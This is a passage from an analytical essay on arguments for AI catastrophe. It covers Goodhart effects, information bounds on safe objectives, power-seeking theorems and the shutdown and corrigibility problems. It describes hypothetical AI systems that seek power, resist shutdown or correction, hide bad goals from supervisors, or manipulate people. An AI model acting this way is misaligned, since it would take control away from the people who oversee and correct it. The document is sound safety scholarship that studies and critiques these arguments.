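*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. It first challenges the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, which it calls the objective satisfaction assumption. The assumption fails because a model of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, the model learns from a finite sample of data, and training stops before finding the best solution available. For example, an image classifier that has mostly seen insects on leaves may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers wanted.

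There is always a gap between what developers intend and what they get. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure the tail of this gap. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can avoid the strong case only if the gap has a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves free. They conclude that the strong case is a "plausible default", and that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

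The claim that a gap is inevitable is well supported, but the claim about its tail is not. An independent, normally distributed error can vary more than the goal, which gives it the thicker tail, but the result is still benign. Having many free dimensions does not establish a heavy tail either, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends to be close to normally distributed. A single heavy-tailed component would make the total heavy-tailed, and more dimensions give more chances of one, but someone would still have to show that there is one.

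Some direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to score well on it. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward model's error has a light tail, loosening this penalty can increase the chatbot's usefulness without limit. If the tail is heavy, some versions of the chatbot can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world applications and that future sources of reward could have them.

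*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved and then reduced performance on a more trusted standard. The fall could be the start of the lasting loss that the strong version of the argument predicts, or it could be a temporary dip. An experiment of limited length can't show where true value ends up.

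The evidence makes the strong case a real possibility that nobody can rule out for a new system, but it doesn't show that the strong case is the default. Not knowing the shape of an error is no reason to think that the worst shape is the likely one. Even where the strong case holds, true value may fall only to that of an unselected candidate. Maier and colleagues rely on steps 3 and 4 of the argument to get from there to a loss of control.

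Their practical proposal survives some of this criticism, since caution can make sense when the danger is merely possible. But the uncertainty that motivates a limit on optimisation also makes it hard to choose one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with a small power-law error and a bounded goal, selection can begin to do harm when it picks around the best candidate in a few hundred. With an error of the same relative size and a goal that also follows a power law, harm begins only at around the best candidate in four million. A developer who doesn't know which case applies cannot tell whether a given safety margin is too small or far larger than necessary.

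### Two baselines for catastrophe

Whether falling back to the average is harmless depends on what is being averaged. An average sequence of random actions does very little, but an average arrangement of the world's matter would kill everyone. Marklund and colleagues base their account of catastrophe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* on this difference. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

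Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between two baselines and count expected performance below it as catastrophic. The first baseline, the contemporary value, is the best that people could expect from an agent acting with no information about either the world or their wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there, so people would keep roughly what they have now. The second, the primordial value, is the best they could expect from a fully capable agent maximising an objective unrelated to their wishes. A robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit its arbitrary objective, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

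Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measures how bad an outcome is by where its value falls between the value without any agent and the value of an unrelated course of events. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly worse off than no robot would, but Marklund and colleagues don't want to call that a catastrophe. If the value without an agent is 0.8 and the unrelated value is 0, an agent that delivers 0.79 has undone about 1 per cent of what people had, and one that delivers 0.1 has undone nearly 90 per cent.

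### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about people's true objective if a fully capable maximiser is to stay above the safety threshold. With T for the threshold and B for the baseline term (the primordial value plus half its standard deviation), the minimum in bits is

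(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

The quantity p is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome.

A toy case from the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, and that outcomes fall at random into a thousand groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer has to write the objective before knowing which. The agent will then choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the objective has to give a safe outcome the highest score in every group. Picking out a safe outcome with certainty takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per group. Being right half the time takes about 2.3 bits per group, which is the value of the expression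 in square brackets when T is 0.5 and B is 0.01. At that success rate, a thousand groups take about 2,300 bits, nearly all of them for groups that will never be attainable.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information. The table shows how much that amount depends on the formula's other inputs when the safety threshold is held at 0.5.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
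|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9.0 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a trillion | 9.0 trillion bits | 1.1 terabytes |

The first amount is about the length of a short novel. If designers gathered it by asking people to choose between two options, each choice would provide at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million choices, a large but feasible project. The second would fit on a laptop, but gathering it the same way would take roughly 290 choices from every person on Earth. Attainability accounts for nearly all of the difference. The baseline term has much less effect because it enters through a logarithm.

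Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure. Specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work, meaning the whole stream of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, they say, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracketed part of the formula to reach even one terabyte, the baseline term would have to be almost inconceivably small. If an agent with an arbitrary objective had one chance in a trillion of producing a perfect outcome, and otherwise produced worthless ones, the brackets would come to less than 10 bits. "Prohibitive" may still be the right word, since nobody knows how attainable outcomes are in the real world, but that conclusion depends on a number the theorem does not supply.

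The bound also concerns averages, so an objective that contains too little information gives an expected value below the threshold but can still lead to some good outcomes. Meeting the bound doesn't make an objective safe, because a designer could supply plenty of information and still leave out the part that mattered.

### Learning about many outcomes at once

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Human values are not independent in this way. Anyone who learns that a nationwide blackout at noon is terrible can infer that one at 12:01 is terrible too. A short rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied" covers a vast number of outcomes.

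Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and partly address it. They divide outcomes into classes, where all outcomes in a class have the same value and the values of different classes are independent. The bound then has the same form, but it uses the attainability of the most attainable class instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that this probably doesn't help much, because if similar outcomes in a deterministic world are either all attainable or all unattainable, a class is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

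This last assumption suits narrow classes, whose members differ only in trivial details, but not the broad classes that make generalisation useful. For example, "the grid runs normally this year" covers an enormous number of possible histories. Most of them may be out of reach for reasons such as the weather, but the agent needs to reach only one. If a capable agent could reach even one class nine times out of ten, the minimum would drop from millions of bits to fewer than three. The task might still be hard, since people would have to draw the classes correctly, but the theorem would no longer prove that it is. The practical force of the result depends on a fuller account of generalisation, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

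They also assume that the proxy learns what people want only from the designer. Yet they point out in a later paper that the present state of the world reveals much about what people want, because people have spent a long time arranging it to their liking. An agent that found houses full of intact vases could infer that the owners want them unbroken. Language models similarly learn from huge amounts of text that nobody wrote as a specification. Such information could cover part of the requirement without extra work from the designer, but only if it shaped the agent's objective as well as its predictions of what people will do.

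### Less pressure or a changing objective

Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They penalise the agent for moving away from the harmless policies behind the contemporary value, and adjust the optimisation pressure with a parameter. They prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy and some level of pressure give people more than the contemporary value. The proof requires only some chance that the harmless policies differ in how good they really are, so that a slight push towards the better ones can help.

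In the land example, too, a crude proxy that counts only crops does good until half the land is cultivated. But the theorem shows only that a good setting exists. It gives no method for finding one, and the gain might be tiny. Limiting the pressure also limits the benefit. The theorem doesn't address whether designers can build such limits into a capable system, or whether the limits would hold.

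The other way to avoid the problem is to stop treating the objective as fixed. In the toy case, the designer needed thousands of bits only because the objective had to be complete before anyone knew which group of outcomes was attainable. If the designer could find out which group it was before giving guidance, 2.3 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover this and that fixing an objective in advance is clearly not the best approach. They suggest that designers could give feedback as they watch the agent work, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want.

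AI companies already do some of this updating when they retrain and replace their models in response to complaints and failures. But updating can prevent a catastrophe only if people notice the problem while they can still undo the damage. A coding agent that has modified the grid's simulator has removed one of the ways they would notice. The agent must also accept the new objective, which it would have a reason to resist if step 4 is right.

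## Why very different goals favour gaining resources and power

A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes diamonds both need energy, raw materials and a way to move them around. Step 3 of the argument, instrumental convergence, is the broader claim that gaining resources and power helps to achieve very different goals. If it is right, people who didn't know a powerful AI system's goal could still predict that it would tend to seek resources and power.

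### Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, arguing that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five of these: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

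An agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. If someone changed a paperclip maximiser's goal to minimising paperclips, the world would end up with fewer of them, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Better thinking and technology help an agent find good plans and carry them out. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Omohundro's remark that all computation and physical action need space, time, matter and energy, and that more of these resources would help with almost any goal.

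An AI could seek power without anyone building in a desire for it. Arbital compares this to air travel, where passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a ticket-buying instinct. An agent would also drop any of these means when it stopped being useful. A chess program usually protects its pawns but sacrifices one if that leads to checkmate. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would accept its own destruction if a better-equipped successor with the same goal were ready to take over.

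### Regions the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early mathematical model of this reasoning. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. An agent has a pool of resources, such as energy, materials and machines, and divides them among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores only the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

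Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. Suppose also that the agent can extract at least as many resources from the region as it uses in doing so, and that these resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then interferes with the region, since doing so doesn't lower the score there. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

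They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region contains 0000, and the people's region contains 0101, a pattern they like. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn one bit for every bit it flips, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. An agent that valued 1s equally in both regions would also destroy the people's pattern, because it would turn the eight bits into five 1s and three burnt bits.

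Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI could take resources from both space and Earth, in reply to critics who suggest it would leave people alone because space has so many. It would leave the Earth alone only if extracting its resources used up more than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics expect AI systems to trade with people, since trade is also useful for many goals. In their model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that the agent trades only while trade gets it more than force would, so people are safe only as long as they can make force use up too many of the agent's resources.

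The mathematics is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect readers who already find Omohundro's claim obvious to find their theorems trivial. Their model also assumes that the agent has unlimited ability to plan and that extra resources never harm it. In reality, an agent that grabs resources may provoke others to stop it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the model is really about how an agent trades some things it values against others. That seems right. The model refutes the idea that an indifferent AI would be harmless, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to be indifferent.

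### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) compared what would be best for many possible goals, instead of studying one agent's goal. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, appeared at a major conference in 2021.

Their agent moves around a world with a finite number of states. Its goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and the agent receives that much reward each time it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate determines how much future rewards count. For a patient agent, they count almost as much as present ones.

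In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits and can't come back once it has chosen one. One exit leads to a shutdown state, where the agent stays for ever. The other two lead to rooms with two states each. In the room on the right, the agent can settle in either state. In the room on the left, it can settle in only one, and can visit the other only by moving back and forth between the two.

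Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an agent acting optimally could collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. The current state's reward doesn't count, because the agent can't control it. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then gives the agent the least power, because it is stuck with a single number, which averages 0.5. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two random numbers averages 0.67. For a very patient agent, the left-hand room averages about 0.58, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the second state.

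The theorem concerns what is best for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of "most". Suppose we shuffle a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. An option is best for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that option as favour the alternative.

Thorstad's paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates the counting with a numerical example. An agent gets a reward of 3 for being shut down, 2 for each state in the left-hand room and 1 for each state in the right-hand room. If it is patient, it shuts itself down. There are 30 distinct ways to distribute those five rewards among the five states, and they favour the following choices.

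| Best choice for a patient agent | Versions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 12 |
| Left-hand room | 9 |
| Shutdown | 6 |
| Tie | 3 |

Turner and colleagues prove the result by pairing the versions, without having to list them. If a version makes the left-hand room better than the right, swapping the two rooms' rewards, state by state, makes the right-hand room better, because it offers everything the left one did and more. Each version that favours the left has its own swapped partner that favours the right, so the versions favouring the left can't be in the majority. A similar argument shows that patient agents tend not to end up in any one particular final state when others are available. Shutdown is usually a single final state, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. Avoiding death in the video game Pac-Man is also best under most reward functions, even ones that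 have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

This result is less circular than it may look, because even as Turner and colleagues define power, gaining it is not always the best move for most goals. In one of their examples, one path leads to three possible final states and another leads directly to two of the same three. The first path gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the second is better for two-thirds of random reward functions, because it leads more directly to the final state they reward most.

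Their theorem is about keeping options open. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks involve hidden information, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The last caution matters most because their count gives every shuffled version of a reward function the same weight, including versions that nobody would choose.

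### Agents that are not perfect optimisers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the assumption of optimal behaviour can be replaced by a weaker one, that the agent is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the player values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Only two of the six possible orders make the ghost, which means death, the best ending. The same kind of count works for many other ways of making decisions, including learning by trial and error and even choosing an ending at random. Turner's website, turntrout, also includes satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct variants that lead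 to survival, the settings that favour survival outnumber the rest by at least n to one. This result doesn't apply to a player that walks into the ghost whatever its settings, because that player is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most of the treasure lies outside a first room full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not get out of that room, so no choice of reward would have sent it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could explore far more of the game, so it could be directed to many more outcomes, most of which require leaving the room. They speculate by analogy that training methods good enough for a wide range of real tasks would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

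Turner now prefers this version. On his website, turntrout.com, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, and says that the 2022 paper, unlike the earlier one, has a chance of applying to realistic agents. The 2022 paper removes the original theorem's least realistic assumption, but it still counts possible settings and does not show which ones developers are likely to choose.

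Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by considering only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its behaviour equally well. Training does not limit the rewards of states the agent never visited.

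Suppose the trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it collects the reward for that state once, whereas if it carries on, it can return to some other state again and again. For any goal that fits the training and favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these repeatable states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals being counted favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90 per cent.

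The proof requires a patient agent that has learned a goal, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which no state seen in training can be reached. An agent that lost a point for every step might do better by stopping. The proof also treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely, which is its most doubtful assumption. When researchers moved the coin, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level, as it had in training, rather than behaving as if it had picked a new goal at random. To predict patterned failures like this one, researchers need to know how training shapes behaviour, which they can't learn by counting goals.

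### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* begins by separating three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

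The argument from unbounded optimisation needs the last claim, but Bostrom's reasoning mainly supports the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want more money, but only a few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

The comparison works because people care about many things. A maximiser with an incomplete objective might have nothing to hold it back, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent has nothing of the kind. But this reply relies on step 1, that the objective omits something important, and on step 5, that the system pursues the objective without limit, so step 3 alone is not enough to get from the argument's first claim to its last.

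Thorstad then raises three challenges to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He calls the first "premise shifting". The theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but the argument needs agents that would disempower humanity. An agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to save the whales or to help people. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent with dangerous goals harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the agent has such goals.

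His second challenge is about how easily the threat could be removed. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders who accept this have also accepted that there is an easy way to make AI safe. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state.

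Dreamland would not work as a safety measure, because an agent that wants paperclips has no use for what it offers. It is still a good objection, because it shows that the result depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, and that choice has no bearing on what an agent wants.

Arbital's version of the thesis avoids the problem by considering only goals that a short computer program could express, such as making diamonds or keeping a button pressed, instead of arbitrary lists of rewards. Few of those goals would be best achieved by an activity like counting sheep, which gains no resources or power. But Arbital presents this as an intuitive judgement, not a proof, and developers choose neither short programs nor rewards at random.

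Thorstad's remaining challenge is that the agent that values shutdown at 3 will shut itself down, even though most shuffled versions of its values would favour something else. The number of such versions matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

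This is Thorstad's best point, and it also applies to the later theorems. A count of possible goals becomes a probability only when combined with an account of how an agent gets its goals. However, his example depends on his upbringing. He could be similarly confident about an AI system only if its training were comparably good at instilling decent values, and whether it would be is one of the main points in dispute.

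### Weaker biases and a problem of timing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what would follow if an agent's basic desires were random. In Thorstad's summary, the agent would be biased towards preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or power.

The bias towards keeping options open may even favour leaving people in place, since an agent that disempowered humanity would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow's results are therefore much weaker than the thesis requires. They don't show that an agent would be safe, however. An agent that dislikes leaving things to chance may well dislike having unpredictable people around, though whether it would act on that dislike depends on what else it wants.

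In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards preserving goals. They argue that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because it only requires the agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and pursues them on Monday, then gives up that goal on Tuesday. It pursued the goal for as long as it had it, so it was never instrumentally irrational.

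The timing objection shows that changing one's goals isn't always a failure of reasoning. A student who gives up on becoming a doctor hasn't made a mistake about how to become one. Capable agents could therefore revise their goals. But the objection has much less force against an agent that is already a maximiser, because a maximiser chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Suppose engineers plan to change a paperclip maximiser's goal on Tuesday. On Monday, it can compare letting them with stopping them, and stopping them leads to more paperclips. It would therefore try to stop them if it expected the attempt to save more paperclips than it used up.

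### How much of the thesis survives

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is equally useful to an agent whether evolution or engineers produced it. This is a reply to some sceptics, who say that power-seeking is a human trait with an evolutionary history that machines don't share. But Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that training AI systems not to seek power might not be very hard if people try, an effort that had no counterpart in human evolution.

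*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that training would be so reliable. A system with far-reaching bad goals might behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the bad goals that motivated its good behaviour. This partly answers Thorstad's question of how an agent could end up with bad goals despite decent training, but it assumes that the system already has those goals and understands its situation well enough to hide them.

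*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful defence of this thesis, and sets out to defend only this premise. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected score and that nobody knows anything about its goals. Each position the agent could be in offers a set of gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra gambles enlarge the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually improves the agent's position in this way, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the outcome that its death would have brought. Free information can't make the agent worse off either, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

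Most real choices, though, open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will choose the veto, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 will choose the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

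| | Expected score with the veto | Expected score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent would choose the veto and the second would choose the boost. Neither option is simply more powerful than the other, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which it will prefer.

Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This would tempt most maximisers, whatever their goals, unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up too much to get it. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for such dominance and seeking it is dangerous. Even there, an agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering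 a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

The thesis would be worrying even if power-seeking were not highly probable. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough. But the theorems don't establish that probability, which depends on the goals AI systems actually acquire and the drawbacks that seeking power would have for them.

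The first of Thorstad's three claims therefore mostly holds, since resources and power would help with a very wide range of goals. The second holds for maximisers in fairly simple situations but becomes unreliable when power has to be traded against other things. The third is unproven as a general claim about intelligent agents, but a narrower version is hard to reject. A maximiser will probably take control if its goal always benefits from more resources, people's welfare counts for little in that goal, and it can take control without giving up much. Those conditions come from the other steps of the argument, so step 3 is a reason to think that a bad goal would be much more dangerous, but not that an AI is more likely to have one.

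## Why human oversight can count as an obstacle to a goal

The people who run an AI system can usually switch it off, retrain it or take away its tools. Step 4 of the argument is that this power lowers the expected score of a system with a fixed goal, and so gives the system a reason to resist.

### What an interruption costs

Suppose an agent will succeed at its task with probability 0.9 if everyone leaves it alone, but there is a 0.1 chance that someone stops it first. Its probability of success is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Ruling out the interruption would raise that to 0.9, so the agent would gain from any way of doing so that otherwise reduced its chance of success by less than 0.09.

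Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that, for many kinds of settled goal, a possible human override lowers how much of the goal an agent can expect to achieve. Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This reasoning doesn't depend on the particular task or require any hostility towards people. The agent would value avoiding a power cut just as much.

An agent with this incentive might still not act on it. It might fail to notice the incentive, have no means of acting on it, expect to lose more than 0.09 by trying, or care more about other things. The incentive alone also doesn't show how current systems behave, although *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists task prioritisation among the reasons AI agents have given for not complying with shutdown requests.

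The figure of 0.09 also depends on people being just as likely to stop the agent when it would have succeeded as when it would have failed. If they stopped it only when it was about to fail, the interruptions would not reduce its chance of success, and if they corrected its mistakes, oversight would raise that chance. But if they objected to the goal itself, they would stop the agent when it was about to succeed, and the reduction would rise to 0.1. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to resist oversight when it has the wrong goal.

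Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this incentive would lead to catastrophe only under substantial further assumptions. The agent would have to resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause a disaster and people were telling it to stop. A disaster would hinder many of the goals an agent might have, and an urgent request to stop is evidence that one is coming. An agent could prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when someone asks, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when he tells it to.

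Thorstad makes the same point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which implies that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, only about what happens as a result, but an agent that respected people's wishes would care about the interference itself. Thornley also argues that engineers would struggle to make an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being dangerous, as his dog does.

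Thorstad is right that the incentive alone shows little about agents with many goals. But his reply doesn't apply to a maximiser whose objective leaves out human wishes, because neither the request nor the disaster would affect its score. Like step 3, step 4 is dangerous mainly in combination with step 1.

### Penalties and prohibitions

Penalising a maximising agent for interfering with its off switch deters it only if the penalty outweighs the gain it expects from interfering. If interfering is worth 0.09 and the penalty is 0.05, the agent still gains 0.04 by interfering. A penalty of 0.2 would deter it here, but not if the chance of interruption rose to 0.5, because avoiding interruption would then be worth 0.45. The designers would have to set the penalty higher than the largest gain the agent could ever expect from interfering.

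In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that however large the penalty is, the agent still has a reason to search for something the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They think it is already a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if its designers are confident it will find nothing. They compare adding such a penalty to putting a cooling unit inside a toaster that burns the bread, instead of fixing the heater.

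A prohibition can instead make the agent discard every option that involves interfering with oversight before it chooses the best of the rest, so no gain is large enough to restore a discarded option. People often decide things this way. For example, an honest accountant comparing two job offers doesn't work out how much she could embezzle at each firm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a related approach that gives shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for disobeying a shutdown command.

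Both approaches still need a good definition of interference or obedience. Strict priority has a further problem, because an agent can never be certain that it would shut down properly. If nothing else can outweigh a tiny improvement in that probability, the agent will never do its work. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, much as Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

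### The corrigibility problem

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction. Such an agent, which they call corrigible, would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and wouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and would keep itself and any new systems it builds open to correction. The researchers studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button.

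In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal score if they don't press the button, and a separate payoff for shutting down if they do. It is hard to decide how large that payoff should be.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 0.5 chance of pressing the button. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can give up 1 point of its normal score to change that chance to 0.1 or 0.9. Its expected scores are as follows.

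| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

With a payoff of 5, the agent loses by being shut down and will make sacrifices to avoid it, while with a payoff of 15 it gains and will make sacrifices to bring shutdown about. Soares and colleagues prove that the first problem arises generally when the payoff is too low, and the second when it is too high. An agent that seeks shutdown can also be dangerous, because if it can't reach the button itself, it has a reason to do something bad enough to make people press it.

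Any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 would make this agent leave the button alone, but only because it loses a whole point by meddling. If it lost a tenth of a point instead, the safe range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03. The right payoff also changes as the agent works. If luck doubled the value of its normal work to 20, a payoff of 10 would be too low.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, see an advantage in giving shutdown a high payoff. An AI whose goal is to shut down will press its off button if it can reach it, so one that works out how to escape human control will switch itself off rather than harm anyone. They argue that the risk of it manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious. However, such an AI does useful work only while it can't reach the button, which is also when it has a reason to manipulate people.

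A more exact remedy is "utility indifference", a technique that Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, devised. It keeps adjusting the shutdown payoff so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their version, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

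The agent won't give up anything to preserve its shutdown behaviour either. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop on command would take slightly more effort, it won't make that effort, because the adjusted payoff makes up for any loss, however badly the shutdown goes.

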